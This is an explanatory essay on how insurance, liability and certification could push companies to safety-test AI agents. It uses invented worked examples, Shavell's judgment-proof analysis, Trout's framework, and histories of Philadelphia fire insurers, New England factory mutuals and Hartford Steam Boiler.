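# Insurance-linked certification and testing of AI systems

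## Insurance, liability and certification: the basic ideas

Insurance-linked certification is an arrangement in which an insurer considers safety test results before deciding whether to cover something and at what price. Insurers have long done this for physical goods. Property insurers paid for standards and certificates for electrical equipment when electricity brought new hazards, and car insurers funded crashworthiness ratings after the Second World War (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). A handful of start-ups now want to do the same for AI, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC planned to offer a written standard, audits and liability coverage together for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions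 through software tools as well as producing text.

The central question is whether insurers can make others test AI systems for accident risks. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to want fewer of them, and they control the coverage their customers want. How much influence this gives them depends on how insurance policies work.

### One claim, from start to finish

Larkfield, a fictional travel agency, puts an AI agent on its website to answer questions and change or cancel bookings. (All figures in this example are invented round numbers.) Larkfield pays $3,000, called the premium, for a one-year insurance policy. In March a school asks the agent whether it can still cancel a group trip free of charge. The agent says cancellation is free until two weeks before departure and cancels the booking. The deadline was actually 60 days before departure and had already passed. The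 school loses $40,000 and sues.

Larkfield makes a claim, which is a request that the insurer pay. Liability insurers generally also provide the legal defence, as Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue note in the Cato Institute's condensed version of their 2012 article *Outsourcing Regulation*. Here the lawyers cost $20,000 and the insurer settles for the full $40,000, for a total of $60,000. Larkfield pays the first $10,000, its deductible, and the insurer pays the other $50,000.

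The insurer also pays only up to the policy limit, which for Larkfield is $1 million. If a court awarded $3 million to many customers together, Larkfield would have to pay the other $2 million itself. If it owned only $500,000, it would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages a court could award and so would not be deterred by the part it could not pay.

Larkfield's policy is liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder legally owes to others. If the agent had instead sent $30,000 in refunds to people with no right to them, Larkfield would have lost its own money and owed nobody anything. Only first-party insurance, which pays the policyholder's own losses, would cover that. The type of insurance also affects who can demand a test. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that a health insurer does not ordinarily track which products its members buy or how safely they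 use them, whereas a manufacturer's liability insurer collects details of design, inspection and quality control. Similarly, Larkfield's liability insurer can ask to see how the agent performs, while the school's own travel insurer could do little about it.

A liability insurer owes nothing, though, unless Larkfield is legally liable. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved a similar dispute. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused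 a loss. The tribunal found all five. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

If the airline's argument had won, its liability insurer would have had nothing to pay in cases like this and no reason to ask for a test. The sum would fall entirely within a deductible like Larkfield's, so an insurer would worry more about larger losses, or about the same wrong answer given to thousands of passengers.

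Finally, the policy has to cover this kind of loss. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from coverage, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Affirmative coverage names AI losses, while silent coverage comes from a policy that neither names nor excludes them. Larkfield might have silent coverage under an older policy written without AI in mind, such as an errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in services performed for others. Such a policy may cover the school's claim only because nothing in it excludes the claim, and Larkfield and its insurer may not know whether the claim is covered until they dispute it.

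### From expected loss to premium

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If four in every hundred companies like Larkfield have a claim each year that costs the insurer $50,000, the expected loss is 0.04 × $50,000, or $2,000 per policy. *A Regulator's Introduction to the Insurance Industry* (Klein, 2005), a textbook for American insurance regulators, divides the premium into this amount, called the pure premium, and a second part for expenses, which includes sales, claims handling, taxes and the cost of the insurer's capital. If that part comes to $1,000, Larkfield pays $3,000. It pays more than it can expect to get back in order to avoid the risk of a much larger loss.

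Selling many policies makes the business safe for the insurer. With ten such policies, it collects $30,000 and loses money if there is a single claim. With a thousand, it collects $3 million and expects 40 claims. If the claims are independent, there will be between about 28 and 52 in most years, and even 52 would cost only $2.6 million.

Klein gives four conditions that make a risk insurable: many similar and independent policyholders, a premium low enough to attract buyers, losses that are accidental, and losses that are easy to establish. Hurricanes and epidemics violate the independence condition, and AI might too. If all thousand companies built their agents on the same underlying model, and an update made that model more likely to get cancellation terms wrong, 400 of them might have a claim in one year. The insurer would then owe $20 million after collecting $3 million in premiums.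 This is accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. A related danger is tail risk, the chance of a very unlikely event with very large losses, which a few ordinary years of claims will not reveal.

Insurers protect themselves with reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In one common form, listed in the NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms* as excess of loss reinsurance, the insurer pays all claims up to a set amount and the reinsurer pays the excess. If Larkfield's insurer kept the first $5 million, its reinsurer would owe $15 million in the bad year. Klein notes practical limits to how far insurers can spread such risks. The insurer's owners bear the losses that remain. In a stock insurer the owners are investors, and in a mutual they are the policyholders themselves.

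### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Before it bought the policy, Larkfield paid an employee to read a sample of the agent's conversations every week and correct its mistakes. Now a serious mistake costs the company at most $10,000, as long as the total stays under the policy's limit, so Larkfield gives the employee other work. Having someone else pay for the loss weakens the incentive to take care, which is called moral hazard.

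The deductible is one remedy, since it leaves Larkfield with part of the loss. Klein also lists policy limits, discounts for safety measures, policy conditions, and refusing to insure people who show no commitment to safety. Deductibles and limits restore the incentive to prevent losses, but they do so by giving the policyholder less insurance.

Because of moral hazard, insurance makes the world safer only if insurers' loss prevention reduces harm by more than their coverage increases it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the resulting fall in harm the net regulatory effect. Persuading Larkfield to put the employee back on the job would not count, because without insurance the employee would never have left it. The effect is measured against a world where the same companies have no insurance and face only the market, the courts and their own interest. Uninsured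 companies may already take too little care, for instance because they are judgment-proof, which leaves insurers room to reduce harm.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most coverage when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose that half of the thousand companies have tested their agents carefully and face a 1 percent chance of a claim each year, while the other half have not and face a 7 percent chance. The average is still 4 percent, and an insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart charges everyone $3,000. A fair price for a careful company, with an expected loss of $500, would be $1,500, so many careful companies leave. The careless ones stay because their fair price would be $4,500. Once they are the only customers left, the insurer has to charge that much to break even.

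Insurers tell them apart through underwriting, which is deciding whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. Much of this depends on long questionnaires that applicants fill in about themselves. Checking every answer is expensive, so insurers often accept the form as true and investigate only the customers who later make a claim, as Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. If the insurer then finds a material falsehood that it relied on, it can cancel the policy retroactively and refuse to pay. This discourages lying, but it doesn't help when applicants don't know the truth themselves. Larkfield may sincerely believe that its agent is accurate without ever having measured its accuracy.

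### Standards, tests, audits and certificates

An independent test could supply the missing measurement. "Tested", "audited" and "certified" have settled meanings in older industries, but people in the AI industry use them loosely. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the international vocabulary, and the table applies it to Larkfield.

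| Term | What it is | Who usually provides it | In Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Written requirements | Standards organizations, trade associations, governments | The agent must give the right cancellation terms in 99 of 100 trial conversations |
| Test | A measurement by a fixed procedure | The maker, the buyer or an independent laboratory | 500 trial conversations, 497 of them correct |
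| Audit | A systematic check of records and other evidence against the standard | An independent auditor, often from the certification body | The auditor reads the test logs and the complaints file |
| Certification | A formal statement that the object meets the requirements | An independent certification body | A certificate, valid for one year |
| Accreditation | A formal statement that a tester or certifier is competent | An accreditation body | Confirmation that Larkfield's certifier knows its trade |
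| Insurance | A promise to pay for specified losses | An insurer | The policy with the $1 million limit |

Boilers and buildings are usually checked by inspection, in which an inspector examines the object itself and relies heavily on professional judgement. A company may also vouch for its own product in a supplier's declaration of conformity, which Carnahan and Phelps consider suitable mainly where the risk is low or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Certification in the strict sense must come from someone independent of both the maker and the user.

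A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the cord's safety doesn't help if the heating element is the danger. Similarly, a certificate that Larkfield's agent keeps personal data private would not be evidence about cancellation terms. Certifiers keep a certificate valid through surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks at intervals, but if an agent's underlying model changes between two checks, the agent may behave differently from when it passed.

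Insurance differs from everything else in the table because the insurer loses money when the agent fails. A certifier can be wrong about Larkfield and still keep its fee, but the insurer has to pay the school.

### Three ways to tie a certificate to a policy

Insurance and certification are tied most closely when the certificate is a condition of coverage. The insurer refuses to sell Larkfield a policy until it has a certificate, or writes into the policy that the certificate must stay valid. Cyber insurers already require certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication, and Trout wants AI insurers to sell policies only to companies that meet a robust safety and security standard. How much pressure this puts on Larkfield depends on how badly it needs insurance. If its corporate clients will not sign without proof of coverage, it will pay for the testing. If nobody asks for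 proof, it can go without both the certificate and the policy, or look for a less demanding insurer. A strict condition can also hurt the victim. If the certificate lapses and the insurer refuses the claim, the school can collect only what Larkfield itself can pay.

An insurer can instead sell to certified and uncertified companies alike and charge the certified ones a lower premium. Car insurers did this with Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars, and Ben-Shahar and Logue say the discount was often 20 percent. They prefer this to a flat requirement in one respect, because companies that can take the precaution cheaply will do so and the rest will pay the higher premium. A company can compare the discount with the cost of testing. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has this model in mind when he compares its audit to airbags and anti-lock brakes, but Goldman reports only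 that agents that pass "could" get better terms, which is a much weaker commitment than a published discount.

In the loosest tie, the insurer treats the certificate only as evidence. Larkfield attaches it to the application, and the underwriter weighs it along with the questionnaire and the company's past claims. It may change the decision, lower the price a little, or make no difference. Underwriters ordinarily use such discretion where data are thin; Klein calls it judgment rating, a subjective price for cases that the standard tables do not fit. But Larkfield cannot know beforehand how much weight the insurer will give the certificate, so the policy alone gives it little reason to buy one. A certifier's claim that its certificate helps with insurance could refer to any of these ties, so it is worth asking which one.

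Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can regulate conduct more effectively than the state, and sometimes do, because they have better information than government agencies and are disciplined by competition. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in a way that encourages companies to reduce their risks. Trout sets out their argument in order to answer it.

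## How a premium can reward safety testing

The disagreement over insurers as safety regulators is largely about whether a company gains more from testing its AI system than the testing costs, and whether insurance raises or lowers that gain. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out the general case for any company that might harm others.

### The decision to test

Let x be what a company spends on precautions in a year, p(x) the probability of an accident, and L the size of the loss. More precaution lowers p, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost is x + p(x)L, the cost of the precautions plus the expected loss. Shavell calls the x that minimizes this total the efficient level of care. At that point −p′(x)L = 1, so the last dollar spent on precautions prevents one dollar of expected loss. The same reasoning applies to a single precaution,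 which Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

Medlow, an invented company with invented figures, has an AI agent that schedules chemical deliveries for factories. Each year, there is a 4 percent chance that the agent makes a serious mistake and causes a spill that costs the neighbours $10 million. Medlow could cut that chance to 2 percent by spending $120,000 a year on testing the agent and fixing the problems found. The expected annual loss would fall from $400,000 to $200,000, so the testing is well worth its cost. The example assumes for now that Medlow is liable for any spill it causes, careful or not (strict liability), and that it cares only about its average costs. Under these assumptions, Medlow would test if it could pay the full $10 million.

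But Medlow owns only $3 million, so it can lose no more than that even if a court orders it to pay $10 million. It therefore minimizes x + p(x) × $3 million instead. Testing would reduce its own expected loss by only $60,000, from $120,000 to $60,000, but would cost $120,000, so Medlow will not test. This is the judgment-proof problem. Medlow would need at least $6 million in assets for testing to pay for itself.

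Suppose Medlow has an insurance policy that covers the whole $10 million for a flat premium of $400,000, the expected loss without testing. This ignores the insurer's expenses. Medlow now pays x + $400,000, so testing saves it nothing. If the insurer instead charges p(x)L, the premium falls to $200,000 when Medlow tests, and Medlow's cost is again x + p(x)L, the sum that defines efficient care.

| Medlow's situation | Yearly cost without testing | Yearly cost with testing | Does it test? |
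|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $10 million | $400,000 | $320,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, $3 million in assets | $120,000 | $180,000 | No |
| Fully insured, flat premium | $400,000 | $520,000 | No |
| Fully insured, premium follows the risk | $400,000 | $320,000 | Yes |

The discount has to be bigger than the cost of the testing, which is 30 percent of the premium Medlow would pay without testing. A 20 percent discount, like the one car insurers often gave for Lojack, would save Medlow only $80,000, so Medlow would turn it down. A deductible could not replace the discount, because if the premium were the same with or without testing, Medlow would have to bear $6 million of each loss, twice what it owns, before testing was worth the cost.

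The example's result depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company that took proper care owes nothing, so by testing, Medlow would avoid its whole $120,000 expected loss rather than half of it. Testing would then break even at exactly $3 million in assets instead of $6 million, provided that courts recognized it as proper care and made no mistakes. Trout also recounts the economist Randolph Beard's point that money a company spends on care is money its victims can't collect if it goes bankrupt, so care costs a poor company slightly less than it appears to. For Medlow the difference is 2 percent of $120,000, or $2,400 a year, and it shrinks as accidents become rarer.

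Much more depends on whether the insurer can see x. Shavell thinks it usually can when the precaution is a physical device that someone can check cheaply, and often cannot when the precaution is behaviour, such as how well an electric utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant. When an AI agent is tested, an underwriter can read the report, but would find it much harder to learn whether Medlow's engineers fixed the failures properly or only fixed the cases on the test.

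Even when an insurer can see a precaution, it may not give a discount for it. *Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz 2026), an article on home insurance and climate change, cites California figures from August 2023 showing that only 14 of 102 home insurers gave discounts for protecting an individual property against wildfire. Some insurers raised premiums for owners who had paid for well-supported protective measures, or stopped insuring them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) raises similar doubts about insurance for AI, using cyber insurance as a precedent. The last row of the table shows what an insurer could offer Medlow, but an insurer would still have to decide to offer it.

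### Why Medlow would not buy the policy

Medlow would also need a reason to buy the policy. Uninsured and untested, it expects to lose $120,000 a year. The untested premium is $400,000, and even if Medlow tests and gets the full discount, it pays $320,000 in all. Seventy percent of the premium would pay for the $7 million of liability that Medlow could not have paid itself. That part protects the neighbours, so Medlow has no selfish reason to buy it.

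In Shavell's model, a smaller policy wouldn't help Medlow. With $3 million of coverage, a $10 million judgment would still leave $7 million unpaid and take everything Medlow owns. Only coverage beyond the first $7 million would save any of its assets. In practice, a small policy may be worth something to Medlow, because policy limits tend to dictate what cases settle for, as the Cato Institute version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article notes. But it also gives the insurer less to lose and less reason to ask about testing.

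Risk aversion leads some companies to buy insurance. Shavell shows that a risk-averse company buys coverage only if its assets exceed a critical level, and that this level is lower when insurers can observe the company's care, because the coverage is then complete and worth more. Companies below that level will buy coverage only if someone else requires it, such as a legislature or a customer who will not sign a contract without proof of insurance.

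But compulsory insurance can backfire. Suppose a rival of Medlow's has $8 million in assets. Without insurance, it tests, because testing saves it $160,000. If it has to buy full coverage at a flat premium, it stops testing, because it no longer has anything to lose from a spill. Shavell proves that compulsory full coverage produces efficient care if insurers can observe care, and no care at all if they can't. This is the strongest reason to want a reliable test before insurance becomes compulsory.

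Even a flat premium can lead a company to shut down an agent that costs more than it is worth. Suppose Medlow's agent earns $250,000 a year before accident costs. Without insurance, Medlow keeps it running because its own expected loss is only $120,000. If Medlow must buy insurance at a flat premium, its cheapest option costs $400,000, so it shuts the agent down. That is the right result if those earnings fairly measure the agent's worth, because even with testing the agent would cost $320,000 a year in expected harm and precautions. Trout relies on a similar effect when he argues that crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems, could still slow the AI industry. Such premiums would discourage risky activity without rewarding any particular precaution.

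*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) adds that such requirements may keep out companies that have few assets but whose activity is worthwhile. A rule that Medlow must own $10 million would be blunter still, because it would exclude Medlow even if the agent earned $500,000 a year and could easily pay its own premium.

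All of this assumes that the neighbours can sue and win. Insurance "likely will not work without liability", according to the Institute for Law & AI's 2025 comments on a California working group's draft report about frontier AI policy. If no court awards damages for a harm, the insurer does not count it in L, so it adds nothing to the discount.

### When insurance adds care

For a company with $20 million, a responsive premium only preserves the testing it would have done without insurance. Medlow would never have tested on its own, so if a responsive premium gets it to test, the resulting 2-percentage-point drop in risk is a net regulatory effect in Trout's sense.

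Trout generalizes this into a two-step framework. First, he asks what was distorting companies' incentives before they bought insurance, because insurers can improve the outcome only where such distortions had made it worse. A lack of assets is the best-studied distortion, but he lists several others. A founder with plenty of money may believe that the chance of a spill is only 1 percent and that testing would halve it. By that estimate, testing would save only $50,000 in expected losses, so the founder skips it. A $400,000 quote from an insurer who has seen other companies' accidents might change the founder's mind. Fixes may also be expensive to discover but cheap for competitors to copy. A disaster at one company may hurt the whole industry, which leaves each company hoping that the others will pay for prevention. And a company may expect the government to bail it out.

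Trout argues that insurers have the least potential to improve safety where accidents are small and harm a company's own customers. Customers who notice that a product is dangerous buy something else, which already gives the company some reason to make it safer. The neighbours of a chemical plant cannot apply this pressure because they are not its customers. He expects insurers to help most with accidents that are rare, very large (over $100 million in his classification) and harmful to outsiders, because psychological biases are also strongest for such events.

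The second step is to ask how much of this potential insurers would realize, which in his account depends on four things:

- **The policyholder.** Insurers put more effort into large commercial customers than into consumers. Manufacturers are fewer, and they can produce the information an insurer needs.
- **The risk.** An insurer facing frequent small claims can wait and let the claims data build up. One that has promised to pay for a catastrophe cannot afford to wait, and has to investigate beforehand. Fast-changing technology makes this harder, and unclear liability may make lawyers a better investment for the insurer than safety.
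- **The insurer.** Specialized insurers, and mutuals above all, have the better record of controlling moral hazard.
- **The market.** Competition among insurers sometimes spurs them to prevent losses and sometimes discourages them.

The framework is useful as a list of what to check, but it doesn't produce an answer by itself. Trout deliberately leaves the sizes of the effects unquantified and draws mostly on theory in the first step. Two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether insurance would make a given industry safer. (What researchers have measured in other industries is a separate matter.)

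Trout also has an interest in the answer, because he is a research fellow at AIUC, which would gain customers if people accepted that insurers make AI safer. He states that he finished the research before he joined and that AIUC did not fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported it. However, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an article he wrote with AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, also lists him as a consultant to the company.

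### The insurers' tools

Ben-Shahar and Logue give two reasons why an insurer would want to reduce the risks it covers. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can offer a lower price and win customers. And once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it saves by preventing losses. If Medlow's insurer has already collected $400,000, it could pay for the $120,000 of testing itself, cut its expected claims by $200,000 and keep the $80,000 difference.

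*Outsourcing Regulation* lists eleven tools, seven for use before an accident and four for use afterwards. The most basic is a premium that varies with the risk. Insurers often adjust it to a customer's own claims record, a practice called experience rating, and they pool data through shared rating bureaus. Experience rating works well for a large employer with injuries every month. Medlow's insurer would learn very little from it, because even without testing Medlow has an accident only once in 25 years on average. The insurer of a company like that needs evidence other than past claims, and a test result is the obvious candidate.

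Trout reports that two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, regard deductibles as the absence of insurance rather than a way for insurers to control risk. He answers that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour. That may be true of someone deciding whether to lock a car, but it would take a $6 million deductible to justify Medlow's testing budget.

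Insurers can also reduce risk by supplying knowledge rather than money. Medlow knows what precautions it has taken, but may not know that testing would halve its risk. An insurer with many customers can better estimate that effect and advise them. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels, and pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how a customer built its landfill. Insurers also write safety codes, pay for research into safer methods and press governments for stricter rules, as car insurers did for airbags.

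Codes and shared technology are especially valuable where one customer's precaution protects others. A thief who can't tell which cars have a hidden Lojack transmitter has to be wary of all of them. The owner who bought the transmitter can't charge the neighbours for this protection, but an insurer that also covers the neighbours' cars gets some of the benefit and can pass it on to the owner as a discount.

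After an accident, the insurer's adjusters investigate and decide what to pay, and in the process they turn vague legal standards such as reasonable care into simple rules a policyholder can follow. Under most policies, the policyholder must also limit the damage or lose coverage. Medlow might have to switch its agent off at the first sign of a bad delivery, and its insurer might choose the clean-up contractor, as environmental insurers do. Medlow would also risk retroactive cancellation if it invented test results.

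The remaining tool, the exclusion, can defeat the purpose of the others. Medlow has a reason to avoid a careless practice if its policy excludes that practice, but a policy that excludes everything its AI agent does again leaves it with $3 million at stake and no reason to test. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" because they are excluding AI risk instead of setting standards for it.

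### When rival insurers copy the prevention

Someone has to research which tests predict accidents and which fixes prevent them. Abraham and Schwarcz object that an insurer who pays for this research cannot keep the benefit, because once the method is known, its rivals can demand the same precautions and offer the same discount without paying for the research themselves.

The size of the problem depends on how many customers the insurer has. Suppose there are 50 insured companies like Medlow, and discovering the testing method that halves their risk takes $1 million of research. After testing costs, the method is worth $80,000 per company per year, or $4 million across the industry. An insurer with five of the companies would gain $400,000 in the first year. When the policies came up for renewal, rivals that had copied the method would cut their prices, and the insurer would have to match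 them. It would never recover its $1 million, so it doesn't do the research. An insurer with 40 of the companies would gain $3.2 million in the first year, so it would go ahead.

Trout uses fire insurance to illustrate the argument for a concentrated market. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, and an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood captures most of that benefit. But Schwarcz points out that modern home insurers have little reason to promote community-wide measures such as controlled burns and brush clearance, because they sell to one household at a time and for one year at a time. He proposes letting towns negotiate group policies for their residents, which would bring together enough households to give the insurer a reason to promote these measures.

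A shared laboratory achieves a similar result without a dominant insurer. If ten insurers that each cover five companies split the cost of the research, each pays $100,000 and gains $400,000 in the first year. Car insurers have long funded vehicle crash tests this way through a shared institute. An insurer could still refuse to contribute and use the published results, but a few large insurers can pressure each other far more easily than millions of drivers could.

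In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so it doesn't matter to them whether they receive the savings as profit or as lower premiums. If Medlow and the other 49 companies formed one, they would spend $1 million and save $4 million a year. A mutual that covered only five of them would have the same problem as any small insurer: an outsider could copy its methods and win over its members by charging a price that didn't include research costs.

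A legal mandate helps by stopping companies like Medlow from dropping their coverage when the premium rises to pay for the research. It doesn't stop one insurer from copying another unless it also steers the whole industry towards a single insurer, which is roughly what Trout wants for catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. But an insurer with no competitors could demand useless precautions for years. Ben-Shahar and Logue trust insurers to regulate well partly because those that demand such precautions will lose customers to competitors.

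## Factory and boiler insurers: inspection as a condition of coverage

The Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752, had no local competitor for its first 32 years. According to the Library Company of Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*, the company refused to insure houses with trees nearby after a burning shade tree set fire to a member's house. Owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival insurer, known as the Green Tree, in 1784. The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline* dates the ban to the same year, though the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* has it in force by 1781. The older company lifted the ban in 1810 but charged an extra deposit for trees until 1823.

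### What the Philadelphia insurer required

AIUC's founders cite this company as a precedent for AI insurance. In an article with Trout, they write that Franklin "solved Philadelphia's fire crisis" through market incentives rather than regulation, in a city of tightly packed wooden houses.

The Philadelphia Contributionship inspected houses and priced their coverage by risk. *Surveying the Present*, the company's essay based on its minutes, describes how two master builders, Joseph Fox and Samuel Rhoads, surveyed houses before the directors decided whether to cover them and at what rate. Brick houses with nine-inch party walls got the best rates if they also had a door onto a roof with iron rails, which helped people fight chimney and roof fires. Owners of wooden houses with plastered wooden partitions paid the most. From April 1768, the clerk would not order a survey of a house outside the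 city until the owner had put in the rails and a trap door. In 1769 the company stopped insuring wooden buildings.

But Philadelphians were building in brick before they had an insurer. The Swedish naturalist Pehr Kalm described a town of 2,076 houses in 1749, with homes "of stone or brick" (reproduced in LEARN Quebec's *Pehr Kalm, Swedish naturalist, during a visit of the 13 Colonies*). A poem from the 1730s, reprinted by the National Humanities Center, describes a street of "firm Brick Buildings high". Neither writer counted the brick houses, and both may have been looking at the better streets. Still, their descriptions make it hard to credit the insurer with the change from wood to brick.

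Regulation also mattered more than Trout and colleagues suggest. According to the local history page *The Philadelphia Contributionship*, the company refused to cover Mrs. Lydia Biddle because of an unlawful wooden bakehouse next to her home, so in her case it was enforcing an existing law. In 1795 it joined other insurers in asking the city to ban wooden buildings in crowded districts. Its own ban did not apply to uninsured owners. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia says that the company's ban encouraged brick construction, and it probably did among owners who wanted coverage. The city still had large fires, including one in 1850 that destroyed 354 buildings.

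### The New England factory mutuals

Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, equipped it with fire doors and an early sprinkler system, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history. He then asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer refused. Small State Big History, a website on Rhode Island's past, explains that insurers of the time ignored a mill's own loss record and risk, so the owners of safe mills subsidized the owners of dangerous ones.

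In 1835 Allen and other owners of well-protected mills founded the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company. According to RPS Online's *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, it admitted only factories with low risks and adequate fire protection. Inspectors visited each plant every year, and according to the Insurance Hall of Fame's *Zachariah Allen*, members' plants had every protective device then available. The company returned any premiums left after losses and expenses to its members as a dividend.

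A standard of "every device available" gets stricter whenever someone invents a better device. Early mill sprinklers were perforated pipes, and someone had to turn on the water. Automatic sprinklers, whose heads open in the heat of a fire, went on sale in the 1870s, and the factory mutuals came to expect them in their members' mills. Equipment that had been good enough in 1835 would not have passed inspection in 1890.

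But the mutual could have charged low premiums just by admitting safer mills, without preventing any fires. Suppose 100 mills each have $50,000 of coverage (the figures are invented). Fifty are well protected and have a 1 percent chance of burning down each year, while the other fifty have a 3 percent chance. An insurer that ignores the difference has to charge each mill $1,000 a year to cover its losses. If the protected mills form a mutual, they need to pay only $500 each, and the others have to pay $1,500. The mutual's members have halved their premiums, but the 100 mills together still expect two fires a year.

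The mutual also gives owners a reason to make their mills safer. The owner of an unprotected mill can now save $1,000 a year by meeting the mutual's requirements, which was impossible when everyone paid the same. If twenty owners do this, the expected number of fires falls from 2 to 1.6 a year. Hagley reports that Allen's company was already offering lower premiums to low-risk mills in 1836. Because the company was so new, most of that saving must have come from choosing safe members.

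Trout prefers mutuals to other insurers as private regulators and wants the companies that build the most capable AI models to form one. Some of the factory mutuals' success came from refusing to insure bad mills. If a mutual for a handful of AI companies did the same, it would lose its influence over the company that most needed supervision.

Small mutuals also struggle to pay for large losses. In the example, the mutual collects $25,000 a year, so a single destroyed mill would use up two years of premiums. According to RPS Online, Allen founded a second company, Rhode Island Mutual, in 1848 because one mutual could not bear the loss of an entire factory, and he helped set up others around New England.

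### Why investor-owned fire insurers were slower

Stock fire insurers sold through local agents, who earned a commission on each premium. If an agent gets 15 percent and a factory's premium falls from $1,000 to $300 after the owner installs sprinklers, the agent's commission falls from $150 to $45. An insurer that expects to keep a fixed percentage of its premiums as profit also earns less when premiums fall. Edward Atkinson, who became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, criticized the stock companies for collecting premiums to pay for fires instead of preventing them.

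The criticism is somewhat too simple, because until a policy comes up for renewal, a stock insurer gains from every fire it prevents. It can also lose a safe mill's business by refusing to lower the premium, as Allen's insurer did.

The way stock insurers divided their risks may have mattered just as much. According to the business historian Dalit Baranoff, an 1835 fire bankrupted 23 of New York City's 26 local fire insurers, and the survivors learned to spread their policies widely. Later in the century, companies rarely covered more than $10,000 on one property, and 20 or more firms might share the insurance on a single commercial building. Suppose inspecting such a building costs $100 and prevents $500 of expected losses. The inspection is worth doing, but 20 insurers with equal shares would each save only $25, so none would pay for it alone.

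Stock insurers also covered whole business districts, where one fire could destroy everything, a danger that the factory mutuals could largely avoid by choosing well-built mills. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business there, and policyholders recovered only about 40 percent of what they were owed. Baranoff blames competition, which had pushed premiums down to short-term costs and left nothing to cover a fire that might come once in a generation.

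Stock insurers eventually found a way to pay for inspections by cooperating. Their national association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, turned to fire prevention and statistics in 1877 and left prices to local boards of agents. During the 1880s these boards inspected properties and drew up detailed rating charts. Some adopted schedule rating, which charged owners extra for defects such as missing fire doors and rewarded them for improvements. This was roughly the discount Allen's insurer had refused him half a century earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also credits the wider insurance industry with funding laboratories and safety guidelines from the late nineteenth century, including for electrical goods.

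The boards that inspected buildings also fixed insurance prices, so customers paid more. By 1906, 19 states had passed laws against this price-fixing, but insurers evaded them by setting "advisory" rates. The higher prices made policies more reliable. After the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906, insurers paid around 90 percent of what they owed. Baranoff attributes that to cooperative pricing, but credits better construction and firefighting with ending the great city fires.

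### Hartford Steam Boiler

Boiler inspection began before boiler insurance. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, Frank Fitch traces the business to England. A disastrous explosion there in 1854 led steam users in Manchester to form an inspection association the next year, but the association paid nothing when a boiler exploded. In 1859 another English company became the first to combine inspection with an insurance policy.

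The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this model to the United States in 1866. Munich Re, its present owner, says that a boiler exploded in the country almost every four days in the 1850s and that factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. Hartford had the American market to itself for 17 years, so no rival could copy what its inspectors learned and undercut it.

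*Scientific American* printed one of the company's early monthly reports, *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. One February, inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, carrying out 84 internal examinations and testing 18 boilers under hydraulic pressure. Corrosion and scale usually build up slowly in a boiler, so inspectors who visit repeatedly can often catch them before they become dangerous.

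Inspection took about half of all premium income, by Fitch's estimate. The formula he recommended for setting premiums shows why. It charges $25 per boiler for inspection and overheads, plus an adjustment for travel costs in the district. For losses, it adds $2 per $1,000 of coverage, and another 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler. Without the district adjustment, a plant with two boilers would pay:

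| Coverage | Inspection and overheads | Expected losses | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $50 | $8.80 | $58.80 |
| $50,000 | $50 | $110 | $160 |
| $200,000 | $50 | $440 | $490 |

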